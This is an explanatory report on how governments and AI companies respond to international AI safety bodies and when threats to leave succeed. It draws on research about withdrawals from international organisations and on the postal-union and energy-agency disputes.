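# How states and AI developers respond to international safety scrutiny, and when threats to leave work

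## International bodies that assess AI safety, and the ways to refuse them

International AI safety scrutiny means any assessment, criticism, inspection or information request by an international body about how safely someone builds or uses AI. The practice is new. In November 2023 the British government hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, which Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, calls the first high-level international process on advanced AI models. Now, three years later, two groups of scientists publish international assessments of AI, governments hold regular summits about it, one AI treaty is open for signature, and the European Union can fine companies that make AI models. Governments and companies under scrutiny have responded by cooperating, staying away, voting no or obstructing, and a few have threatened to leave.

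The meaning of a threat to leave depends on what there is to leave. A company that defies the European Commission can lose a market, while a government that dislikes a scientific report has nothing to resign from. It therefore helps to group the bodies by what they can do to a state or company that refuses them. Most of these bodies deal with general-purpose AI models, the EU's legal term for models that can do many different tasks and that other firms can build into many products. The most capable of these models at any given time are called frontier AI.

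### What each body can do

Two of the bodies only write reports. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which surveys research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. World leaders requested the series at the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, chairs it and has final responsibility for it. More than 30 governments and international organisations nominate people to an advisory panel, which gives only technical feedback. The writers have full discretion over the content, and they recommend no specific policies. Outside reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. So no government or company can veto the report, but it doesn't oblige any of them to act.

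The United Nations has a counterpart, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly founded through its resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends 40 experts, and the General Assembly, in which all 193 UN member states sit, appoints them for three years. At most two may share a nationality or an affiliation. They must give the Assembly one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and military AI is outside their remit. There were more than 2,600 candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026 and plans a fuller one for 2027, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*.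 Bengio co-chairs this panel as well, so the two assessments are less separate than they appear.

A host government invites others to a summit, which ends with a declaration they can endorse or refuse. Summits in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026) followed the one at Bletchley. The next is in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to digitalswitzerland's *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*. Declarations with wide support tend to have little substance. In New Delhi, 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed a call for secure and trustworthy AI that contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). A separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), works the same way for armed forces. It has met in The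 Hague, Seoul and, in February 2026, A Coruña, Spain.

A treaty can bind only the states that ratify it. The first international treaty on AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), its members drafted the text with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States. The treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each party to adopt or maintain measures that keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it leaves the parties considerable discretion. They may apply its principles to private companies directly or take "other appropriate measures", they need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and defence is outside its scope.

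Signatories to this treaty have signalled an intention, but they take on a duty only if they ratify it. The treaty doesn't bind anyone yet because too few have ratified it. By October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. The treaty needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe member states, according to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

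The other treaty forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which 128 states have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade. It operates by consensus, so a decision fails if any participant formally objects (The News International, *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*, 2026). In November 2026 the parties gave themselves two years to draft an instrument on such weapons. They left open whether it will be legally binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

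The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) write technical standards. ISO and IEC are federations of national standards bodies, whose members vote on drafts. ITU is a UN agency in which states are members and companies can take part. None of the three can force anyone to follow a standard, but a law or contract can make one binding by referring to it. Standards can also affect when a law takes effect. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, with the length of the delay depending partly on whether European standards were ready, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

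Companies also volunteer for some scrutiny. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, wrote a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs the framework through which companies report on how they follow it. Several governments also have institutes that test AI models. Rachovitsa counted eight by late 2025, starting with Britain's, and described an international network through which they run joint tests. The institutes get access to the models through partnerships with the companies. A company that declines to report or to give access to a model is, at worst, breaking a promise.

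The European Commission is the exception, because since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, against the makers of general-purpose models. The Commission writes in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that the office can request information, request access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

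### Why the European Union belongs here

The EU is less clearly an international body than the others in this section. It is a union of 27 states with its own parliament, courts and budget, and the AI Act is ordinary law inside it, so one could fairly call the Commission a domestic regulator.

To AI developers in San Francisco or Hangzhou, the European Commission is a foreign authority that acts for 27 governments and asks how safe a model is. The EU also participates in the other bodies. It ratified the Council of Europe treaty as a single party and declared that it would apply the treaty to private companies in the EU through the AI Act.

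The better reason to include the EU is that no other body on the list can punish a company. Without it, the list would cover only bodies that developers can ignore without penalty, and would offer little evidence of how they behave when ignoring a body costs them money. The EU's powers are limited in practice. The Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as its first tool, with formal powers in reserve. Lawfare reported that the think tank Pour Demain judged the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate, and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

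A company dealing with the Commission is also in a different position from a state in a treaty body. It has no seat, vote or membership to give up, but it can leave the European market.

### A ladder of responses

Governments and companies that face scrutiny have roughly ten options, which run from cooperation to open rivalry.

1. Comply: according to the European Commission, most makers of the most advanced models have signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting their duties under the AI Act, and are implementing it.
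2. Comply selectively: Britain co-led two of the institutes' joint testing exercises and refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration, as Rachovitsa notes.
3. Send junior officials: a government might, say, send an embassy attaché to a summit where its neighbours have sent ministers.
4. Refuse to sign: only 35 of the 85 countries at the A Coruña summit signed its principles for military AI on the day, Dawn reported.
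5. Vote against: the United States and Paraguay opposed the appointment of the UN panel's members in February 2026, and lost by 117 votes to 2, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) records.
6. Block: Russian objections over procedure forced the cancellation of several formal meetings at the November 2026 weapons talks, according to The News International.
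7. Withhold information or products: Meta kept a model that handles images as well as text out of the EU in 2024.
8. Threaten to leave: the United States gave notice in 2018 that it would quit the Universal Postal Union unless postal rates changed.
9. Leave: Japan walked out of the International Whaling Commission in 2019.
10. Found a rival: the nearest American example is Pax Silica, a US-led alliance that India joined during the New Delhi summit, as Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported. It deals with semiconductor supply chains, though, and assesses nobody's safety.

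The order is approximate. Blocking a body's decisions can harm it more than leaving, because a state that leaves a consensus forum gives up its veto. A government can also set up a rival body and keep its seat in the original.

The available ways to refuse also depend on the forum. Summits don't hold votes. In the General Assembly, a single objecting state can only force a recorded vote, while in the weapons talks it can stop the whole proceeding. Companies have no vote in the General Assembly and no veto in the weapons talks. When they deal with the Commission, they can comply fully or partly, hold something back, or talk about leaving the market and perhaps do it.

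### Exit and non-participation

An exit threat is a statement that a state or firm will leave a body, treaty or market unless something changes. Non-participation means declining to sign, endorse, attend or supply information, without formally leaving anything. Unlike an exit threat, it requires neither a demand nor something to give up. According to Rachovitsa, the United States did not take part in the second and third joint tests of the AI institutes' network, which is an example of non-participation. It would have made an exit threat if it had said it would quit the network unless the tests dropped a topic.

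Threats to leave and silent absences are easy to confuse because both can end in non-participation, but only a threat comes with a demand. The body can then decide whether to make a concession, meaning a change to its text, findings, procedure or enforcement to keep a participant. Whether it should believe the threat is a separate question that depends largely on how well the participant would do outside. If a participant is absent without making a demand, the body has to guess what would bring it back, if anything would.

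Some cases are hard to classify. The American delegate objected to the UN panel "as currently constituted", which sounds open to negotiation over its make-up. But in the same speech she called the panel and its companion forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", an objection that changing the membership would not resolve. The UN's summary of the meeting also records no threat, so this counts only as a vote against.

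Missing signatures are even harder to interpret. Three weeks after A Coruña, RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, counted 40 endorsements, up from 35. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45. Some governments that appeared to refuse on 5 February may have been waiting for approval from home. Similarly, none of the Council of Europe treaty's 20 signatories has ratified it, and the list of dates does not show whether governments had second thoughts or parliaments are slow.

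### Bodies that nobody can leave

Leaving, in the legal sense, means ending a legal relationship, and treaties usually provide for it. For example, the provisional text of the Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) has an article on denunciation, the formal notice by which a party withdraws.

The UN panel's founding resolution has no withdrawal clause, and one would make little sense because states are not members of the panel. Its 40 members are individuals who serve in a personal capacity. One of these scientists can resign, but a government has no membership to give up. Even if a state left the UN, the panel could still assess research on AI systems built on its territory. Similarly, a government can stop nominating an adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*, but the report will still come out and the government will lose its chance to comment on it.

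A government that objects to the panel can also withhold money or try to have the panel closed. The resolution provided no new funding. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the panel within existing resources and encouraged states and private donors to contribute voluntarily, which a state can decline to do. A state could go further and withhold its UN dues, but under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member whose arrears reach two full years of contributions loses its vote in the Assembly. It would want that vote because the Assembly may decide whether the panel continues when it reviews its digital policy agreement, the Global Digital Compact, in the session that opens in September 2027. To close the panel there, an objector would have to win over most of the states that outvoted it in 2026.

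## When a threat to leave is credible, and what the record of withdrawals shows

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the usual vocabulary for this subject in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with a firm, a club or a state can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them put up with more before they leave. A complaint carries more weight if the person making it could leave, but if leaving is very easy, the people who would have complained loudest go first, which removes the pressure to improve. Hirschman had seen this on Nigeria's railways, where dissatisfied shippers switched to lorries and the railways hardly reacted because the treasury covered their losses.

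Most ordinary diplomacy in an international organisation is voice. In *Exit from International Organizations*, the political scientists von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) count debating, voting and backroom deals as forms of voice, and describe exit as brinkmanship that governments turn to when voice has failed. A threat to leave combines the two, because the member is still talking but relies on what would happen if it left. How much the member can gain from the threat depends on one calculation by the member and another by the organisation.

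### A small bargaining model

Take a member that wants something changed, and a body that can agree or refuse. "The body" is shorthand for the remaining members and the staff. Write S for what staying on present terms is worth to the member, O for its outside option (what it can get if it leaves), and K for the cost of leaving, such as lost goodwill. The threat is credible if

O − K > S

If this doesn't hold, the member would rather back down than go, and the threat is a bluff.

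The body can't see these numbers. It has only a belief, p, about how likely the member is to go if the answer is no. Losing the member would cost the body L. A concession costs it C, plus D, the cost of inviting copycats by showing everyone else that threats pay. The body should concede if

p × L > C + D

As an illustration, suppose staying is worth 6 to the member, the outside option is worth 8, and the member loses 1 by leaving. Leaving is then worth 7, so the threat is credible, and the member needs a concession worth at least 1 to stay. For the body, suppose L is 8, C is 2 and D is 1. It loses 3 (C + D) for certain if it concedes, and 8 with probability p if it refuses, so it concedes only if p is above 3/8.

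A threat can pass one test and fail the other. A bluffing member gets a concession if the body's estimate of p is high enough, while a member that fully intends to leave gets nothing from a body that puts p at 0.2, and then leaves. The model also assumes that the body knows how large a concession it needs to make. In practice it might concede too little and lose the member anyway.

If a rival body opens and raises the member's outside option by 2, leaving nets 9 instead of 7, and the member needs a concession worth at least 3 to stay. If the body's cost rises in proportion, C goes from 2 to 6 and the threshold for p rises from 0.375 to 0.875. The threat is stronger but the concession is harder to justify, so the two sides are more likely to part. If the departing member would take its money and prestige to the rival, however, L rises too, and with L at 14 the threshold falls to 0.5. A rival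 can also turn a bluff into a credible threat. A member whose outside option is worth 6 nets only 5 by leaving and will stay, but with the rival in place it nets 7 and would leave.

A concession can harm the body less or more than it helps the member. The easiest concessions to get are those that matter a lot to one government and hardly at all to the others, as a change of wording can. But if C + D is larger than L, the body should refuse even when it is certain that the member will leave.

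L can even be negative, because the other members gain when one that obstructs everything leaves. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) suggests that the American departure from the World Health Organization (WHO) may have helped the remaining members agree on a pandemic treaty. This is a guess about how the talks would have gone had the United States stayed, but a plausible one.

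D is harder to measure. The best evidence comes from research on Brexit. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) summarises this research: further exits become more likely if the remaining members accommodate the one that is leaving, and voters elsewhere lose interest in leaving when they see an exit go badly. In their 2026 brief, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas advise organisations to review grievances with all members at regular intervals rather than answer each demand as it arrives. This should lower D, because a reform that comes out of a scheduled review looks less like a reward for a threat.

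### Outside options and power

Outside options can also help explain who gets their way in an institution when nobody mentions leaving. Randall Stone's *Controlling Institutions* (2011) distinguishes an institution's formal rules, such as voting weights, from an informal practice of letting the strongest state override them when it cares enough. The other states tolerate this because the strongest state could manage without the institution, and the institution would be worth less to them if that state left. Much of Stone's evidence comes from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), where the United States could soften loan conditions for governments it valued.

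Phillip Lipscy argues in *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017) that international institutions adjust faster to shifts in power when their members can easily get the same service elsewhere. The IMF and the World Bank have nearly the same members and similar voting rules, but many lenders offer development loans, while few can rescue a country in a currency crisis. As Japan grew richer, its voting share caught up faster at the World Bank than at the IMF.

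Lloyd Gruber, in *Ruling the World* (2000), describes a harsher situation, in which a few states that can gain by cooperating on their own go ahead, and the others must choose between joining on the founders' terms and staying out. The latecomers may have preferred the old situation, but it no longer exists. Gruber calls this go-it-alone power. One of his cases is Mexico, which sought a trade agreement with the United States after Canada had got one. A new body can therefore raise O for the states that found it and also lower S for those that remain in the old one.

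Before joining an organisation, weaker states can protect themselves by insisting on a right to leave. In *Insuring the weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans model an organisation with a dominant core and a weaker group of states. Membership gives the weaker states a benefit θ (theta) compared with having no organisation. The core can push through policies that move an amount x from the weaker states to itself, which leaves them with θ − x. If they can leave freely and get 0, they will do so once x exceeds θ, so a core that wants to keep them can't take more than θ. Daßler and colleagues found that, among organisations states created between 1945 and 2014, exit clauses were more common where members decide by majority or weighted voting than where they decide unanimously, as one would expect if the veto that unanimity gives weaker states already protects them.

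Powerful states don't need such insurance, and some proposals aim to keep them from leaving. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* suggests giving major powers special vetoes or posts, which would raise S, and imposing exit penalties on them, which would raise K. A major power would presumably welcome the vetoes but refuse to agree to the penalties.

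### What makes a threat believable

Since a bluffer can make speeches too, a body has to estimate p mainly from actions that a bluffer would find expensive or awkward.

Formal notice is one of these, because the member then leaves by default unless it acts. Most organisations have a waiting period of six months to a year after a member announces its withdrawal, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas. The signal isn't conclusive, though, because a government can revoke its notice before the period ends, as the United States did in both the Universal Postal Union and the WHO.

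Domestic law can raise p further by taking the decision away from the negotiators. American laws of 1990 and 1994 barred funding for UN agencies that admitted Palestine as a full member. UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, admitted it in 2011, and the United States stopped paying. UNESCO's members could have had little doubt that this would happen, which shows that a threat with a high p can still fail if the body considers the concession worse than the withdrawal.

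Cutting funding before leaving is also more persuasive than a speech, because the member loses some influence and goodwill by doing it. But the body then experiences part of L in advance, and may find that it can cope.

A threat to leave is also more credible when it comes from a state that has left before, such as the United States. The *ExitUS Dataset* contains more than 160 occasions since 1945 on which the country withdrew its support from an international agreement or organisation.

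Retracting a threat to leave makes a government's later threats less credible, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note that governments try to avoid a reputation for "crying wolf". The effect depends on why the government retracted. The United States dropped its first notice of withdrawal from the WHO because a new president reversed the policy, and it later gave notice again and left. An organization that had treated the first notice as a bluff would have misjudged the second.

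A state is also less likely to leave a body it depends on. In January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 international bodies, but they did not include the UN, where it has a Security Council veto, or the World Bank, where it has the largest voting share. For a company, the equivalent is its earnings in the market it threatens to leave. Good Authority's *Good to know exiting an international organization*, an explainer by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, lists more ordinary reasons for staying: money already spent on membership, vague or cumbersome exit rules, inertia and loyalty.

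Politicians also threaten to leave a body because it pleases voters at home. If leaving itself would please those voters, p may be high even though no concession would keep the member in, and the body would waste C by conceding.

### Withdrawals since 1914

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas have collected most of the statistical evidence on how often states leave international organisations. They searched news archives for exits from 534 intergovernmental organisations and filled gaps from the organisations' own records. Their 2026 brief counts 488 exits between 1914 and 2022, made up of 387 withdrawals and 101 suspensions, in which the other members excluded a state. Withdrawals average three or four a year worldwide, and the rate has not risen in recent years even though there are many more organisations to leave. Good Authority reports that 127 countries have withdrawn from at least one organisation,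 but only 90 of the 534 organisations have ever had a member withdraw.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas tested explanations for withdrawal in a 2019 study of 493 organisations and about 200 withdrawals since 1945. They summarise the main factors as a gap between a state's preferences and those of the other members, and earlier departures by others. Nationalism made no difference between 1975 and 2014. In the 2026 brief they add that states whose power is declining are more likely to leave. Such a state expects its bargaining position to weaken, so it has a reason to press its demands now, while a rising state can wait.

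Researchers disagree about whether organisations with more authority lose more members. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite one study that found more withdrawals from such organisations and another that found no relationship, and their own tests also found none. The present evidence therefore does not show that giving stronger powers to any body that scrutinises its members drives them away.

About half of withdrawing states return to the same organisation, according to the 2026 brief; the 2024 article puts the share at 40 percent. The United States has left and rejoined UNESCO more often than most. It announced its departure in 1983, returned in 2003, left in 2018, returned in 2023, and is due to leave again on 31 December 2026. Good Authority reports that two-thirds of withdrawals were attempts to negotiate change. That figure warrants some caution, because governments that leave would prefer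 to describe their withdrawal as an attempt at reform.

Trump's list of 66 bodies partly breaks with this record. The United States had previously withdrawn from 18 international organisations in total, and never from more than two in a year. But Good Authority points out that only six of the 66 are formal intergovernmental organisations, and some, such as the UN University, have no member states. In Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2026), an interview about their book, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas accept that future exits may differ from the pattern in their data, which stops in 2022.

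These rates cover only organisations with at least three member states, a founding treaty and an independent secretariat, which limits how far they apply elsewhere. That excludes informal groups such as the G7, and it would exclude AI summits and panels of scientists. The data also don't cover companies that leave markets.

### What leaving costs the state that goes

Leaving an international organisation mostly damages a state's reputation. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, found that after a country withdraws, analysts rate it as a worse political risk and investors lose confidence in it. Its chance of winning a temporary seat on the UN Security Council falls, and other states become less likely to sign treaties with it. The material damage was limited on average, though they tested this only for economic organisations.

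Averell Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* measures the diplomatic harm from withdrawal more closely. Schmidt started with every multilateral treaty on the UN's register from 1945 to 2010. These 2,579 treaties had 74,255 ratifications and only 572 cases in which one state left while others stayed bound. Because one departure can prompt another, Schmidt kept only the 222 that came first. Schmidt then used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how two groups change over time. The comparison was between the leaver's former treaty partners and states outside the treaty, based on how often each group ratified agreements with the leaver before and after the withdrawal.

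After a state left a treaty, its former partners ratified 7.9 percent fewer agreements with it over the next seven years. States outside the treaty did not change their behaviour. The drop was larger when the exit attracted more attention, and it spread to agreements on other subjects only after exits from security and economic treaties. Schmidt argues that partners react to the breaking of a commitment they were part of, and illustrates this with France's 1966 withdrawal from a NATO agreement on the status of forces, which angered the allies even though they knew it was coming.

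A drop of 7.9 percent is a real loss, but a government with a serious grievance could tolerate it. Both studies measure only states that chose to leave. States that expected severe losses from leaving presumably stayed, so the average loss among leavers understates what a typical member would lose by leaving. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas give this strategic selection as one reason they expected material losses to be low.

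### What it costs the organisation

The worst outcome for an organisation is collapse. To find out how often this happens, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas followed 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died. They counted an organisation as dead if it fell below three members, went ten years without a plenary meeting or dissolved its secretariat, but not if another organisation absorbed or replaced it. They used Cox models, which estimate how much an event such as a withdrawal raises or lowers the risk of death at a given time, and controlled for region, purpose, size and the world wars.

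Neither an ordinary withdrawal nor the number of members that left had a detectable effect. An earlier draft of the study, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, had reported that the risk rises when a larger share of members leaves. The published version doesn't support that, which suggests the result depended on choices about data and method.

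When a founding member withdrew, however, the organization's estimated risk of death in the following year was about five times as high. The study acknowledges that the cause may run the other way. The United States and Brazil, both founders of the International Tin Council, dropped out in 1982 by not signing its new treaty, and the council died in 1990. New technology had cut demand for tin and outside producers were flooding the market, so the founders may have seen early that the council was failing.

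The most surprising result is that the withdrawal of an economically powerful member was associated with a lower risk of the organisation's death. The size of this estimate is unreliable. The coefficient is about −37, which in a Cox model almost certainly means that no organisation in the sample died in the year after such a withdrawal, and without any such deaths the model can't be used to estimate how much the risk fell. The raw counts are more informative. Of the 51 organisations that lost a powerful member, five eventually died.

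Even when a body survives a withdrawal, its losses can be large. The UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) lost a quarter of its budget when the United States left in 1996. It cut staff and restructured, and its director general tried but failed to win the Americans back. The reforms persuaded Britain and Germany to stay, but Britain left in 2012 and eight more states followed by 2017. In the model, those later departures belong in L, since they are part of what a body loses by letting an influential member go. They are unusual, though, because most withdrawals involve a single state.

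A member's leverage from threatening to leave seems to be highest when it controls much of what the organisation exists to manage. Australia produced about 30 percent of the world's bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium, when it announced in 1991 that it would leave the International Bauxite Association, which no longer existed by 1997.

### How often states threaten

There is less research on threats than on exits. Diana Panke, Lukas Grundsfeld and Pawel Tverskoi collected 123 threats to leave regional organisations between 1945 and 2022, according to Freie Universität Berlin's *Exit Threats in Regional International Organizations* (2025), a notice about their book. States threatened more often where they had fewer ways to influence the organisation, which fits Hirschman's account that exit becomes attractive when voice is weak. Discontent alone was not enough to produce a threat, because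 states that supported the organisation, either in general or for particular benefits, tended not to make one.

Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi note in *International Organizations in Turbulent Times* that some of the 73 organisations in the sample, including the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, never lost a member. In a separate set of case studies, Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi (2025) found that organisations often strengthened their institutions after threats and exits. The direction of change depended on outside events and on how power and preferences were distributed among the members. Because the cases were exploratory, they show that an organisation can come out stronger, but not how often this happens.

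States left regional organisations more than 50 times over the same period and threatened to leave more than 120 times. If a threat had preceded every exit, states would have carried out roughly four threats in ten. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas estimate that states carry out only about one in ten. The figures are compatible if many governments left without a public threat, but they also depend on what researchers count as a threat. For example, a president's aside at a rally might be included in one dataset but not in another.

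### The selection problem

A government that gets what it asked for has no reason to go. Nobody carries out a threat that works, so a list of exits omits every success. Only one of the four possible outcomes of a threat puts an exit on the record:

| | The body concedes | The body refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **The member would really leave** | It stays, on better terms | It leaves |
| **The member is bluffing** | It stays, on better terms | It stays, on the old terms |

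The estimate that states abandon 90 percent of their threats to leave is weak evidence of whether threats work, because states drop threats both when they get what they want and when they were bluffing. If 100 governments threaten to leave and all mean it, and the bodies they threaten give way to 90 of them, the other ten leave. If instead 90 of the 100 are bluffing and the bodies refuse them all, ten still leave. The share of abandoned threats is 90 percent in both cases, but threats worked 90 times in the first and never in the second.

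The survival figures have a related weakness. As von Borzyskowski and Vabulas observe, an actual withdrawal means that bargaining has failed. The remaining members may have been willing to let the state go. Organisations that could not have survived a departure had the strongest reason to prevent it by conceding. The exits in the data are therefore disproportionately ones that organisations could survive, and they do not show that a body can safely refuse to concede whenever a member threatens to leave.

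Counting threats instead of exits helps only partly, because governments also select which threats to make. In the model by Daßler and colleagues, everyone knows everyone else's payoffs, so the core sees how far it can go and stops there, and no weak state needs to threaten to leave. The right to leave is all that restrains the core, yet an observer would find no threats and no exits. Outside the model, threats should be most common where the two sides disagree about p or about how burdensome a concession would be, and such disputes may not be typical of how outside options affect an institution.

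Even when a concession follows a threat to leave, the threat may not have caused it. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas give Trump's 2018 threat to leave NATO as an example of leverage, because allies then moved faster towards spending 2 percent of GDP on defence. But the allies had agreed on that target in 2014, the year Russia seized Crimea, and had their own reasons to meet it. To tell whether the threat raised spending, one would need to know what the allies were planning to spend before Trump made it.

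## Threats to leave outside AI: postal rates, energy forecasts and nuclear inspections

Unlike in the NATO example, members of the Universal Postal Union (UPU) had put their plans on record before the United States threatened to leave.

### Postal rates, 2018–2019

The Universal Postal Union (UPU), founded in 1874, is now a UN agency with 192 members. It sets the terms on which national postal services deliver each other's mail. When a packet from Shenzhen arrives in Ohio, the US Postal Service delivers it and charges the Chinese post. These charges, called terminal dues, were lower for developing countries, including China. Peter Navarro, a White House trade adviser, estimated that the lower rates cost the US Postal Service about $500 million a year.

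A UPU congress in September 2018 failed to agree on a reform of the rates. According to CEP-Research, a postal trade publication, members agreed only to decide at their regular congress in August 2020, with any change to start in January 2022. That timetable is a fair guide to what would have happened without a threat to leave.

The UPU received the American notice of withdrawal on 17 October 2018, and the withdrawal would have taken effect a year later (UPU, 2019). The White House announced at the same time that the United States would set its own prices for delivering foreign packets, known as "self-declared" rates, by 1 January 2020 at the latest. It promised to rescind the notice if negotiations succeeded. Officials told reporters that they would prefer to stay, according to Daily Maverick.

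Leaving the Universal Postal Union was a poor option for the United States, which would have had to negotiate with individual countries to carry its mail and risked delays and higher costs. The National Association of Counties' *Compromise ensures U.S. remains in the Universal Postal Union* adds that election officials did not know whether soldiers and other citizens abroad would be able to vote by mail. When a government has such a poor alternative and admits that it would rather stay, its threat to leave looks like a bluff.

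But the union had a great deal to lose. Its head, Bishar Hussein, warned that it could collapse without the United States, according to Linn's Stamp News, and postal services feared having to negotiate rates with one another. The union's 192 members form 18,336 possible pairs. In the bargaining model, a loss that large justifies a concession even if the member threatening to leave probably won't.

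The union's Council of Administration sped up its work on reform, and in June 2019 the members voted by postal ballot to hold an extraordinary congress in Geneva that September. The congress could let every country declare its own rates immediately, phase in self-declared rates between 2021 and 2025, or, as the mildest option, keep the existing structure and speed up the planned increases. On 24 September it rejected immediate self-declared rates, which the United States favoured, by 78 votes to 57.

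The next day the UPU adopted a compromise by acclamation. The United States, China and a group of European countries had negotiated it, according to NALC, the American letter carriers' union. Countries that received more than 75,000 tonnes of letter post in 2018 could declare their own rates from 1 July 2020, and the UPU added thresholds to protect developing countries with little mail. Other countries could switch or adjust their rates gradually between 2021 and 2025. The deal capped increases in American rates and required the United States to pay the UPU $40 million over five years, according to CEP-Research's *USA will stay in UPU under “victory” compromise deal*. Navarro compared that payment with $300 million to $500 million in savings and subsidies, the Taipei Times (2019) reported. China expected to pay almost three times as much in terminal dues but supported the deal, and the United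 States revoked its notice of withdrawal.

The threat was one of the clearest successes among recorded exit threats. It brought new rates forward by 18 months, from the January 2022 date in the 2018 timetable to July 2020. It probably changed their content too, since the members had been unable to agree on any reform before the notice arrived.

However, the threat sped up a change that many members already wanted. Hussein said the deal had averted the exit of one member and "many other disappointed countries", and 57 delegations had voted for the faster American option. In return for the majority's agreement, the United States waited six months longer than it had demanded, accepted a cap and made a payment. Those terms probably made the deal less likely to encourage similar threats, because any member considering one could see that the United States had to make concessions.

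### Energy forecasts, 2024–2026

The dispute at the International Energy Agency (IEA) more closely resembles the arguments over AI assessments because it is about what experts should publish. Governments founded the agency after the oil embargo of 1973. It has 32 members, coordinates their emergency oil stocks and publishes an annual *World Energy Outlook*. The outlook contains several scenarios, which the agency does not regard as forecasts.

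The agency's current-policies scenario counts only measures that governments have already written into law. The stated-policies scenario adds announced plans that the agency thinks are likely to go ahead. The net-zero scenario works backwards from zero net emissions in 2050. The choice of scenario makes a large difference to the oil industry. In the 2025 edition, oil demand peaks around 2030 under stated policies, but under current policies it is still rising in 2050, when it is 11 percent above today's level.

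The International Energy Agency (IEA) dropped its current-policies scenario in 2020. In March 2024 two senior Republicans in Congress complained that the agency's outlook had become biased and asked for a more neutral scenario. Fatih Birol, the agency's executive director, defended the omission, writing that the old scenario "was not a policy-neutral approach" (Axios, 2024). On 21 February 2025, a month after President Trump returned to office, the agency said it was considering bringing the scenario back, according to Transport Topics' *IEA Might Revive Dropped Energy Scenario After US Backlash*. Axios' *Key energy agency goes back to the future* (2025) reports that the agency quietly confirmed this in a March calendar notice.

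Chris Wright, the American energy secretary, told Bloomberg in July 2025 that the United States would either reform the International Energy Agency (IEA) or withdraw, a remark quoted in Energi Media's *IEA to project continuing oil and gas growth as U.S. arm-twisting intensifies*. The agency had already announced the scenario's return in March, so the July threat cannot explain that decision. Evans and Nam (2025), in *IEA*, an analysis for the climate website Carbon Brief, attribute the return to heavy American pressure, but their example, a Politico report on the campaign, dates from the summer.

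Earlier pressure fits the dates better. Besides the letter from Congress, in February 2025 Trump had ordered a review of American membership in international organisations, with a view to leaving those that did not serve his priorities (Dabbs and Schonhardt, 2025, *Trump team pushes for ouster of top IEA official*). The agency's managers could see the risk of an American exit without Wright telling them.

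The IEA gives a different reason in *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025). It says it stopped producing the scenario amid the turmoil of the pandemic, and that there is "merit in revisiting" it now that the pandemic and the global energy crisis have passed. This is hard to reconcile with Birol's letter, because in April 2024, after the pandemic and the worst of the energy crisis, he was still defending the omission on grounds of method.

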